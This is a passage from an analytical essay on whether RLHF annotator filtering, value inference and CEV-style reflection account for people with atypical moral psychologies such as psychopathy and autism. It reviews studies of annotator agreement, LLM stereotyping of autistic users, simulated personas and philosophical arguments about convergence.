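She falls below 75% once x exceeds one question in twelve. Daniel may well pass, because people high in psychopathy usually give fairly ordinary moral judgments. Screening for agreement may therefore remove an unusually scrupulous person more often than one who lacks empathy.

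Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect sign of quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least did not help.

Coyne describes a 2022 project in which Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Anthropic did not select the workers by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. Coyne classifies this as an evidence approach because Anthropic hoped to benefit from varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd".

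Much less is known about recent practice. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and found that developers disclosed little about how they select and train annotators or filter the data they collect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the latest systems use anything like the 75% cutoff. *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, argues that narrow annotator pools can exclude people with ADHD, but it is a conceptual review and doesn't measure how often this happens.

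### Attention checks and outlier filters

Some checks test whether people are reading, not what they value. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in the United States to rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 requests. They added three items with instructions to give a rating within a stated range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them, leaving 100. Daniel and Ruth could both pass such a check without hiding their views. It may be harder for someone who has trouble sustaining attention, since the task took a median of 65 minutes.

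Filters that flag unusual answers are riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ones on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers, people who gave careless or dishonest responses. In one dataset, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of AI conversations. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, answered questions about their working lives. One filter, MACE, estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer instead of spamming. The other two, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa, score people mainly on how much they agree with other annotators.

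The filters often kept spammers and removed people who genuinely disagreed. On the survey of crowd workers, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. On the AI safety data, MACE and Cohen's kappa did slightly better than that assumption, but only when they removed a small share of annotators.

The filters failed partly because they were based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who clicks "No" every time will often agree with the majority if "No" is the most common answer, while Ruth, who reads carefully, disagrees with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their answers, because larger cuts moved the average ratings away from those of the honest annotators.

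Better statistical models may help separate spam from systematic disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents one designed to do this. In simulations, it recovered the views of both a majority and a minority with a quarter as much data, but it overestimated disagreement when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. Some items may also have too few minority annotators for the model to distinguish their views from spam, which would be a serious problem for groups as rare as those with atypical moral psychologies.

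### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Some unusual answers do not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the PluriHarms data, another person rated the harm of two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

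When the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues say inattention might explain some of this, but report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

To find out whether inconsistency affects harm labels, they sorted the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

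inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

A value well below 1 means the person rates requests on the same theme similarly. A value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the ratings vary, which is interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and inconsistency was strongly correlated with lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests.

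The details of the paper suggest smaller effects. The two halves differ by 13.2 points, so removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from everyone, groups of consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and groups of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. These add up to 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the headline figure. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes about 11% of verdicts. That is still enough to matter, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

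### Consistent but unusual people

Whether a consistency filter removes people like Ruth depends on what it measures. A filter that asks the same question twice would not penalize her, because she would condemn the polite lie both times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and estimate that repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items can distinguish a careless annotator from a committed dissenter, but not a dissenter who has different values from one who understands the word "harmful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues say that requires other methods, such as interviews.

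The measure behind their harm results, by contrast, never compares two answers to the same question. Suppose Ruth rates every request that involves deception at 90 and every other request at 10, and half the requests in each theme involve deception. Her ratings then vary as much within a theme as across all themes, so her inconsistency is about 1. The filter would classify her as having hardly any preferences, although she follows a strict rule and would give the same ratings next month. People whose moral categories differ from the researchers' themes get high inconsistency scores for that reason alone.

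Another of the study's checks has a similar weakness. One researcher decided which request in each of four pairs should count as more harmful, and the study treated clear reversals of that order as a sign that the annotator had no real attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a reversal could instead reflect an unusual value system.

No direct evidence shows how often these checks remove people with atypical moral psychologies. In one analysis, demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency. But the analysis combined empathy with several other traits, including imagination and familiarity with AI, so it is a poor test of whether filtering for inconsistency would remove someone like Daniel.

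### Whose opinions reward models share

Researchers can also examine finished reward models to see whose views they match. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on survey questions that Americans had answered. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward model and turned the scores into percentages:

share of answer a = exp(r(a)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

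Elle then measured how close these percentages were to those of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a prompt that described a target group did not reliably move a model towards that group's views.

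The similar rankings suggest that the models share some bias, but they may not share anyone's opinions. If a model gives two answers nearly equal scores, the formula assigns each about 50%. A group that splits 55 to 45 will then look closer to the model than a group that splits 80 to 20, even if the model has learned nothing about either group. Groups whose members disagree more could rank higher for this reason alone.

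### What datasets record about annotators

Elle's method could in principle show whether reward models match scrupulous people better than people low in empathy, but only with data that identify both groups. PRISM is one of the most detailed preference datasets, yet the nine characteristics that Elle lists for it are all about background, such as age, education, religion and English proficiency, and include no moral or personality traits.

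Datasets that do record such traits mostly collect judgments other than comparisons between answers. PluriHarms includes questionnaires on empathy, moral concerns and values, but its participants rated requests. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive short texts were and complete a questionnaire on moral concerns such as care and equality. *D3CODE* (2024) also combines offensiveness ratings, in this case of social media comments, with a moral questionnaire. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset on hate speech, records the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but it had only five annotators, all graduate students.

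Some personality datasets are built without ordinary annotators. *PACIFIC* (2026) adds personality scores to preferences that researchers had synthesized, so it cannot show what people with those personalities prefer. None of these datasets combines measured psychopathic or autistic traits with comparisons of AI answers from a large number of people.

Adding a questionnaire would not fill this gap by itself. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, but probably only about one of its 100 participants would count as psychopathic. We can infer almost nothing about how that person judges harm from a weak average effect across the sample. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit people with atypical moral psychologies. They would also have to protect the results. Li and colleagues warn that findings about annotators' traits could be used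 to profile or stereotype people, and a worker's psychopathy score would be especially sensitive.

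## How models misread or stereotype atypical people

If developers recruited annotators with atypical moral psychologies, they would learn more about what these people choose. To predict their choices in new situations, a system would also have to infer their reasons. An assistant often has even less information about a user, perhaps only a remark such as "I am autistic", and may then rely on common beliefs about autistic people.

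### Why choices alone do not reveal values

Most systems that infer values from choices assume Boltzmann rationality, in which β measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. If a system wrongly assumes what someone with unusual values wants, it can also misestimate their β.

Suppose a system assumes that accepting a sum of money is worth one unit more to everyone than refusing it, and then observes a man who refuses money from a cruel organisation nine times out of ten. Under the formula, he should accept with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is never below 50% unless β is negative. If β can't be negative, the best fit is β = 0, which treats his firmly principled refusals as random choices. If the system instead sets β to 1 and estimates his values from his choices, the same behaviour implies that refusing is worth 2.2 units more to him than accepting.

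Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). Even an observer who could predict everything a person would ever do could not tell which combination of R and p produced it. For a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, these explanations all fit:

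- She wants the stranger to live and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants only to perform whatever acts she performs, and always succeeds.
- She wants the stranger to die, but always does what serves her wants worst.

Watching her for longer would not show which explanation is right, because each can account for everything she does. The choice matters because a system that accepted the last one would try to help her by letting the stranger die.

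Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the woman's behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants only to do what she does, add just a short instruction to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation in which she wants the stranger to die is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one to her wants and one to her planning.

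The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But they use examples to argue that the program would be longer, and they call this claim a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a programming language that can briefly express steps such as adding a minus sign.

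People guess one another's motives fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. These assumptions work best for the people they were made to fit. Someone who assumes that everybody feels guilt may read a psychopath's calm after a lie as self-control. A system that learns its assumptions from typical people could make the same mistake.

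### The same choice for different reasons

Even a system with the right theory of how people choose can confuse two people who make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose that Elena and Daniel, the annotator with little empathy, both usually approve of killing one person to save five. Let w be how much someone cares about each life saved and h how much they mind killing the victim. With β set to 1, the probability of approving is

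P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5w − h)))

Elena cares a lot about the five people and also minds the killing (w = 1, h = 3). Daniel cares half as much about the five and hardly minds the killing (w = 0.5, h = 0.5). For both, 5w − h is 2, so both approve 88% of the time. They differ in other situations, such as when saving five strangers would harm no one else but would require giving up something worth 3.5 units to themselves.

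| Choice | Difference in value | Elena says yes | Daniel says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to save five | 5w − h | 88% | 88% |
| Make a personal sacrifice to save five | 5w − 3.5 | 82% | 27% |
| Kill one person to save one other | w − h | 12% | 50% |

Because Daniel agreed with Elena about the killing, a system fitted to her choices would predict that he also makes the personal sacrifice 82% of the time, but he makes it only 27% of the time.

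Asking about killing one person to save one other would reveal the difference. Daniel's answers to the two questions about killing give 5w − h = 2 and w − h = 0, so w and h must both be 0.5. The CNI model's dilemmas likewise vary consequences and norms separately. This solution avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only by assuming that both people follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

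Language models can also match people's verdicts while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models to rate a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' answers with those of two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. Like the people, the models rated the doctor's moral character higher when the doctor reported the fraud.

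However, the models explained the doctor's conduct differently than people did. In the smaller group, people rated the doctor's wish to help others about the same whether or not the doctor reported the fraud. Every model rated it higher after a report, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected more hostility towards colleagues when the doctor reported the fraud (+0.66 points), while the models' hostility ratings changed less and in no consistent direction. These answers show what people suspect about whistleblowers' motives, not what those motives are. Wu and Dreher did not test cases like Daniel's, but a model that tends to assume good motives might well credit him with concern for the five people.

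### Learning how each person decides

More realistic models of decision-making could reduce some of these errors. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) studies how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier research found that people use shortcuts. Some care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and some just count how many facts favor each patient.

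A standard linear model misses such shortcuts. If someone prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with none, the model predicts an even stronger preference for a patient with four. Cousins and colleagues instead learn a two-step model of each person's decisions, which first simplifies each fact, for example by reducing the number of dependents to whether the patient has any, and then combines the simplified facts into a choice. Their models predicted people's choices as well as or better than earlier models, and also showed which rules each person seemed to use.

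Cousins and colleagues note that people's shortcuts vary so much that it is hard to find a single model for a whole population. This is a reason to fit separate models to unusual people. But learning how someone uses information does not always reveal why they use it that way. Two people could ignore a patient's criminal record, one because they believe in equal treatment and the other because they are indifferent to crime.

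### Advice to users who say they are autistic

Chatbots rarely have enough of a user's past choices to fit a personal model, but a user may tell them about a diagnosis. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how this affects the advice that models give. They turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. They then collected 345,000 answers from six models, varying what the user disclosed. To measure the effect of disclosing autism, they calculated

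gap = |p₁ − p₀| / the larger of p₁ and p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are how often a model recommends an option with and without the disclosure. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time otherwise, which gives a gap of 0.79.

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models more often told autistic users to turn down invitations, avoid confrontation, stick with familiar things and stay home instead of going on a date. All six models were well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the exact percentages may no longer apply.

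Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether such advice was good. One appreciated caution that might prevent burnout. Another was furious that a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said of such advice, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Most still said they would disclose their autism when asking for advice, and several preferred to describe particular traits or needs.

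A change in advice is not necessarily a bias. A user who mentions autism presumably wants the answer to take it into account, and some autistic people would rather stay at home. The models were wrong to infer a wish for safety from the diagnosis alone. This resembles the error about Daniel, except that the system assumes the person fits a group's stereotype rather than resembles the majority.

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested two more recent models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using invented profiles of people with autism, ADHD, both, or dyslexia. The models answered 24 questions with no profile, with a profile, or with a profile and detailed instructions, producing 576 answers in total. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how strongly it encouraged masking, which means hiding one's traits to seem typical.

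| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Stating the profile made almost no difference, but adding instructions cut the scores by 44% and 36%, partly because one instruction told the models not to recommend imitating neurotypical behavior. The experiment shows that users can get better advice by saying what they want, and that stating a diagnosis alone may not be enough. It does not show whether the models stereotyped people, because the two judges' stereotyping scores hardly agreed.

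### Writing in an autistic voice

In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote 2,120 sentences from Reddit twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. Comparing the two versions helps to separate problems with the autistic voice from problems with rewriting in general.

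Across 13,274 usable pairs from seven models, the autistic and neurotypical versions kept the original meaning about equally well. The neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original words, scoring 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral NeMo often wrote only the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version, Dolphin Mistral invented new content, and other models described the task instead of doing it.

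Rizvi and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training that favors majority norms. Their evidence is weak, because they did not compare the same models before and after such training. A model can also keep fewer of the original words without misrepresenting autistic people. The sentences come from a dataset built to detect hostile language about autistic people, so many of the writers may not have been autistic. The study shows that several fairly small models handle the task badly, but it does not measure how authentically they write in an autistic voice.

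A smaller comparison in the same study gives clearer examples of misunderstanding. Two autistic adults and several models judged whether sentences were hostile to autistic people. The adults recognised "Was autism speak good back in the day" as a question about the organisation Autism Speaks, while one model thought it was about how autistic people talk. Another model classified as hostile a person's funny story about their mother denying their autism. The detailed comparison covered only 15 sentences, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are.

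Research habits may contribute to this misunderstanding. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviewed studies in which robots interact with autistic people. Most of the studies did not involve autistic people in the design stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage. Most also used the medical model of disability, which treats autism as a problem to correct in the person. Because these studies were about robots, they do not directly explain language models' errors, but developers who don't consult a system's users are less likely to notice its mistakes.

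### Advice that users like and an expert doubts

A system can misunderstand autistic people and still be useful to them. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic workers asked two supposed chatbots about communication at work. One was GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student with three years of work experience. Nine participants preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated it 5.75 for helpfulness and 6.05 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.20 and 4.75 for the student.

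GPT-4's faster and longer replies do not seem to explain the preference. For the last five participants, the researchers made its replies about as slow and as short as the student's, but its lead in helpfulness grew. Many participants had few alternatives. Five said they had no source of help with such problems, and one described her husband's reactions as "pretty hurtful".

A job coach who specialises in helping neurodivergent people then reviewed the conversations. She thought GPT-4 often assumed its users were neurotypical and that it gave some questionable advice. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024), the chatbot told a user who wanted to make friends to walk up to people and start talking, which many autistic people find uncomfortable.

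The participants knew better than the coach what they found clear and comforting, but she had more experience of what tends to work. Nobody followed up on whether the advice helped, so it is unclear who was right. A reward model trained on the participants' ratings would score GPT-4's answers highly, including any that misjudged the participants' situation. Feedback from atypical people is therefore not enough to ensure that a system understands them.

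Other users report similarly mixed experiences. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who described themselves as autistic. Users valued ChatGPT for organising tasks, managing emotions and translating between autistic and neurotypical ways of communicating. The researchers also found risks, including that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions or erase users' authentic ways of expressing themselves. People who post about ChatGPT may not be typical of autistic users, so the posts cannot show how common these benefits and risks are.

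### Simulated people

Developers who cannot find enough people with a rare psychology might ask a language model to simulate them. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. They invented 1,144 people with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, political views and hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

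*The Chameleon's Limit* describes a loss of diversity among simulated people, which it calls "persona collapse". One measure was coverage, the share of real people who have a simulated person at least about as similar to them as their closest real neighbours are. It ranged from 6% to 80%. Most models' answers also formed tighter clusters than people's did and varied in fewer independent ways. Adding more simulated people barely improved the results. Persona collapse would be especially harmful in research on atypical people, because simulations may leave out the rarest people first.

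Models that followed their assigned personalities closely tended to exaggerate them. In each of these models, simulated people assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations on average, and in one model by 13.7. The study compares this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary groups of people. That comparison makes the exaggeration look larger than it is, because the top and bottom thirds of real people on a normally distributed trait would differ by about four standard deviations, measured by the spread within each group. But a difference of 13.7 is still a caricature, so a model told to play someone with low empathy might play someone with hardly any.

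The study did not include the leading proprietary models, which may do better. But there are other reasons to be cautious about simulated participants. *CENTAUR*'s developers said their model could predict behavior in any experiment that can be described in words, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives counterexamples.

### How little research tests moral judgment

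Most of these findings concern communication, social advice or personality. How convincingly a model writes in an autistic voice may not indicate how accurately it predicts autistic people's moral views, such as what they think about a broken promise.

Wohn and colleagues' two dilemmas closest to morality were whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend is unpleasant and whether to correct a colleague's small mistake in front of others. Disclosing autism changed the models' advice very little in both, with gaps of 0.06 or less. This does not show whether the advice matched what autistic people think is right.

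*The Chameleon's Limit* also had its simulated people rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. To measure how varied the answers to each scenario were, the researchers calculated

effective number of answers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

where each p is the share of simulated people who chose that answer. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 5 if all five answers are equally common. One model averaged only 1.20, which is what a 91% to 9% split between two answers would give. Another averaged 4.27. But the study had no human answers to these scenarios, so it cannot show which model was closer to real moral disagreement. A high number could also come from random answers.

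The scenarios come from *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which did compare models with people. All but one of its models were more inclined than people to blame the person who described the dilemma. Of the traits it assigned, political ideology and personality affected the models' judgments most, although in *The Chameleon's Limit* ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers. We can't tell from either result whether a model understands an autistic person, a kidney donor or someone high in psychopathy.

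None of these studies compares a model's predictions with the moral judgments of real people who have a measured atypical moral psychology. Researchers could run this test with existing materials. They could give a model Moran and colleagues' 24 stories and ask it to predict the ratings of both autistic and neurotypical adults. If the model relied on the stereotype of autistic people as unemotional, it might wrongly predict that they would be lenient about accidental deaths. For psychopathy, researchers could use Aharoni and colleagues' sorting task. A model that relied on the stereotype of a remorseless villain would probably predict far worse performance than the offenders achieved.

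## Whether reflection would remove the difference

A model that predicted Daniel's moral judgments perfectly would still describe only what he thinks today. Some proposed alignment targets are instead based on what people would want after learning more and thinking longer. If people with atypical moral psychologies would then agree with everyone else, developers would not have to decide how much those people's present disagreements should count.

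### Extrapolation and CEV

Extrapolation means working out what a person would want if they knew more, had more time to think and understood themselves better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred would not just hand him box A.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, lists three changes that extrapolation makes to a person. The person learns more facts, considers more arguments, and gains self-knowledge and some self-control.

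Self-knowledge can change moral wishes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect the people Steve hurts, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing among Fred's extrapolated wishes. This conclusion depends on Fred already wanting to be less hateful, and a man who was content with his hatred would need some other reason to give it up.

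Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies extrapolation to all of humanity. The AI would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. Under this last condition, the extrapolated people influence one another instead of each reflecting alone. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where their wishes agree strongly enough. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might object to an AI turning them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but would not intervene in their choice of toppings.

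CEV does not assume that everyone would agree about everything. Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread means the person's reflection could end in several different places. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI needs more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something, and if people's wishes are too chaotic, it should stop and fail visibly instead of guessing.

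### The argument for ignoring present differences

Someone who favors a target like CEV could argue that atypical values need no special treatment:

1. The target is what people would want on reflection, not what they want now.
2. People share enough of the same moral machinery, meaning the emotions and ways of reasoning that produce their moral views.
3. Reflection would therefore bring their values together.

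If reflection removed the difference, today's majority might come to agree with atypical people, such as the woman who gives a stranger's need the same weight as a friend's, rather than the other way around. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to catch mistakes that a whole society makes, such as accepting slavery.

Reflection would probably remove some differences. People high in psychopathy seem to misjudge some of what society accepts, and better information would correct that. But where their own standards differ from society's, learning what others think gives them no obvious reason to agree.

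### The pill argument

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky considers how far a shared morality extends. The philosopher Richard Chappell had objected to his theory of ethics. If "wrong" refers to Bob's standards when Bob says it and to Sally's when she says it, Chappell argued, then Bob can call abortion wrong and Sally can deny it, and both can be correct, so they would not really be disagreeing.

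Yudkowsky replied that a person's morality is more like a calculation whose result the person does not yet know than a list of present opinions. Bob could get the result wrong because he has false beliefs about fetuses, or because his upbringing influences him in a way he would reject if he noticed it. If Bob's and Sally's calculations are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, then they really disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken.

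A machine whose only goal is paperclips and one whose only goal is pencils share no such question. Yudkowsky warns against thinking of other people this way. He argues that even psychopaths share our moral frame if, fully informed, they would take a pill that made them non-psychopathic. He says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that neurological damage had reduced his ability to care about others. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse.

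His own willingness is easy to explain, because he values caring about other people. Someone without concern for others may have no such reason. A simple formula shows how much depends on the concern a person starts with:

value of taking the pill = change in own welfare + w × change in others' welfare

Let w be how much a person cares about others before taking the pill. Suppose the pill would leave a man 2 units worse off, through guilt and lost opportunities, and other people 10 units better off. He takes it if 10w − 2 is positive. If w is 0.5, the total is 3 and he takes the pill. If w is 0.1, the total is −1 and he refuses. If w is 0, no benefit to others could persuade him. Some people who count as psychopathic may care enough about others to take it.

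Others might accept the pill for selfish reasons, such as loneliness or the hope of leaving prison sooner. Accepting it for those reasons doesn't show that they share anyone's morality, so people who should fail the test can pass it.

The result also depends on what "fully informed" means. A man might know every fact about his victims' pain without knowing what it is like to be upset by it. If extrapolation has to give him that experience, it produces much of the pill's effect before establishing whether he wants that effect.

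One reader of the essay thought that many people would take a pill that made them psychopaths if it had few social drawbacks. Another said his own happiness was his highest goal, but thought that becoming a sociopath would make him someone else, whose happiness he might not care about. A psychopath could refuse Yudkowsky's pill for the same reason. A third reader asked whether Yudkowsky would tell gay people that they would take a pill to change their orientation if they were fully informed.

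This last question also applies to other atypical people. An autistic adult can prefer not to become neurotypical and still share a moral frame with neurotypical people. Most people would probably refuse a pill that made them care as much about strangers as about their friends, and an extraordinary altruist could see their refusal as a sign that something is wrong with them. The pill test depends on which traits we already regard as healthy.

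### Why similar people might not converge

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts the second premise. He thinks much of Yudkowsky's writing on ethics makes sense only if differences between human brains do not affect the values people would reach on ideal reflection, except perhaps in psychopaths. Arbital concedes that people probably do not all embody the same implicit moral questions. Two people's values can be closer to each other than to a paperclip maximizer's, yet differ enough that neither would want to live in the other's ideal world.

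In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the idea that human values would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He begins with an argument that is usually made about AI but also applies to humans. Two sets of values can recommend the same actions in ordinary life but very different ones to an agent powerful enough to pursue them to the extreme. Classical and negative utilitarians, for example, both approve of giving to charity. With control of a galaxy, a classical utilitarian might fill it with pleasure, while a negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, might prefer to leave it empty.

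Experience tends to correct false beliefs about the world, but not values. If Fred believes there is a diamond in box A, he can open the box and see that he was wrong. Yudkowsky and his colleagues give this difference as a reason to expect that an AI reflecting on its values could end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to people, whose minds are also messy and sensitive to small influences.

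People with the same moral psychology might still disagree after reflection. Suppose Bob and Sally are both completely selfish. Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, and learning more would not make them agree. Few people are completely selfish, but most care more about themselves and their families than about strangers. The third premise therefore does not follow from the second unless reflection also makes people more impartial.

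Carlsmith's argument applies equally to typical and atypical people, so it gives no reason to single out psychopaths. He also thinks a great many humans would create far better futures than a paperclip maximizer. In his view, much of the danger comes from assuming that any single agent has unchecked power.

### Can someone recognize a moral reason and not care?

Reflection would be more likely to change an indifferent person if caring were part of being rational. The philosopher Michael Smith defends a view like this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that someone who judges an act to be right is irrational if they have no motivation to do it. He also argues that, roughly, the right act is the one everyone would want done in the circumstances if they were fully rational. Extrapolation is supposed to make people more rational, so on this view it should also make them want what is right.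 But Smith's account does not guarantee that fully rational people would agree, and if they would not, nothing is right in his sense.

Shaun Nichols used psychopaths to argue against this kind of rationalism in 2002. He described to students a killer who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but does not care. Most students thought the killer did understand that it was wrong, which suggests that people ordinarily think someone can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Nichols also argued that psychopaths seem to reason well enough, so their moral problem must come from a lack of emotion.

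A rationalist can reply that when the killer says "wrong", he only means that other people disapprove. In a philosophy dissertation, Lane uses James Blair's experiments to argue that psychopaths cannot make genuine moral judgments. But the deficit that Blair found largely disappeared when Aharoni and colleagues changed the test. Lane also attributes the inability to make moral judgments to an emotional deficit, which more reasoning might not repair.

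Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom offer a different defence. They argue that psychopaths reason badly about their own interests as well as about morality, for instance by abandoning plans and repeating mistakes that harm them. An experiment that Joseph Newman and colleagues published in 1987 illustrates the problem. Prisoners played a card game for money in which the chance of winning steadily fell. The psychopaths among them played for longer and lost more than the others. The difference disappeared when the players could see a record of their results and had to wait five seconds before the next card.

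If Kennett and Maibom are right, psychopaths reason imperfectly, so their lack of moral concern does not refute rationalism. But this does not show that better reasoning would give them that concern. The five-second wait helped the prisoners keep their own money. Extrapolation might similarly make an impulsive, selfish man patient but leave him selfish.

Kennett also compares psychopaths with autistic people. She thinks autistic people can be conscientious despite difficulties with empathy because they take reasons seriously. This would suggest that respect for reasons can support morality without much empathy. But many autistic people respond normally to others' suffering, so their conscientiousness may come partly from the concern that psychopaths lack.

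### The 2026 exchange: would cruel people become kind?

In 2026, writers on the forum LessWrong argued about where reflection would lead people widely considered evil. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, began the exchange in April with *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. Here "CEV" means one person's extrapolated wishes, although Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity as a whole.

Habryka's claim is narrower than the third premise. He accepts that people might diverge radically as they reflect, but he thinks nearly anyone with secure power, full knowledge and time to become wiser would want a universe full of happy, recognizably human lives. He compares such a universe with an empty one, or one shaped by the values of a random animal or a current language model. Two futures could both be better than an empty universe and still have little in common.

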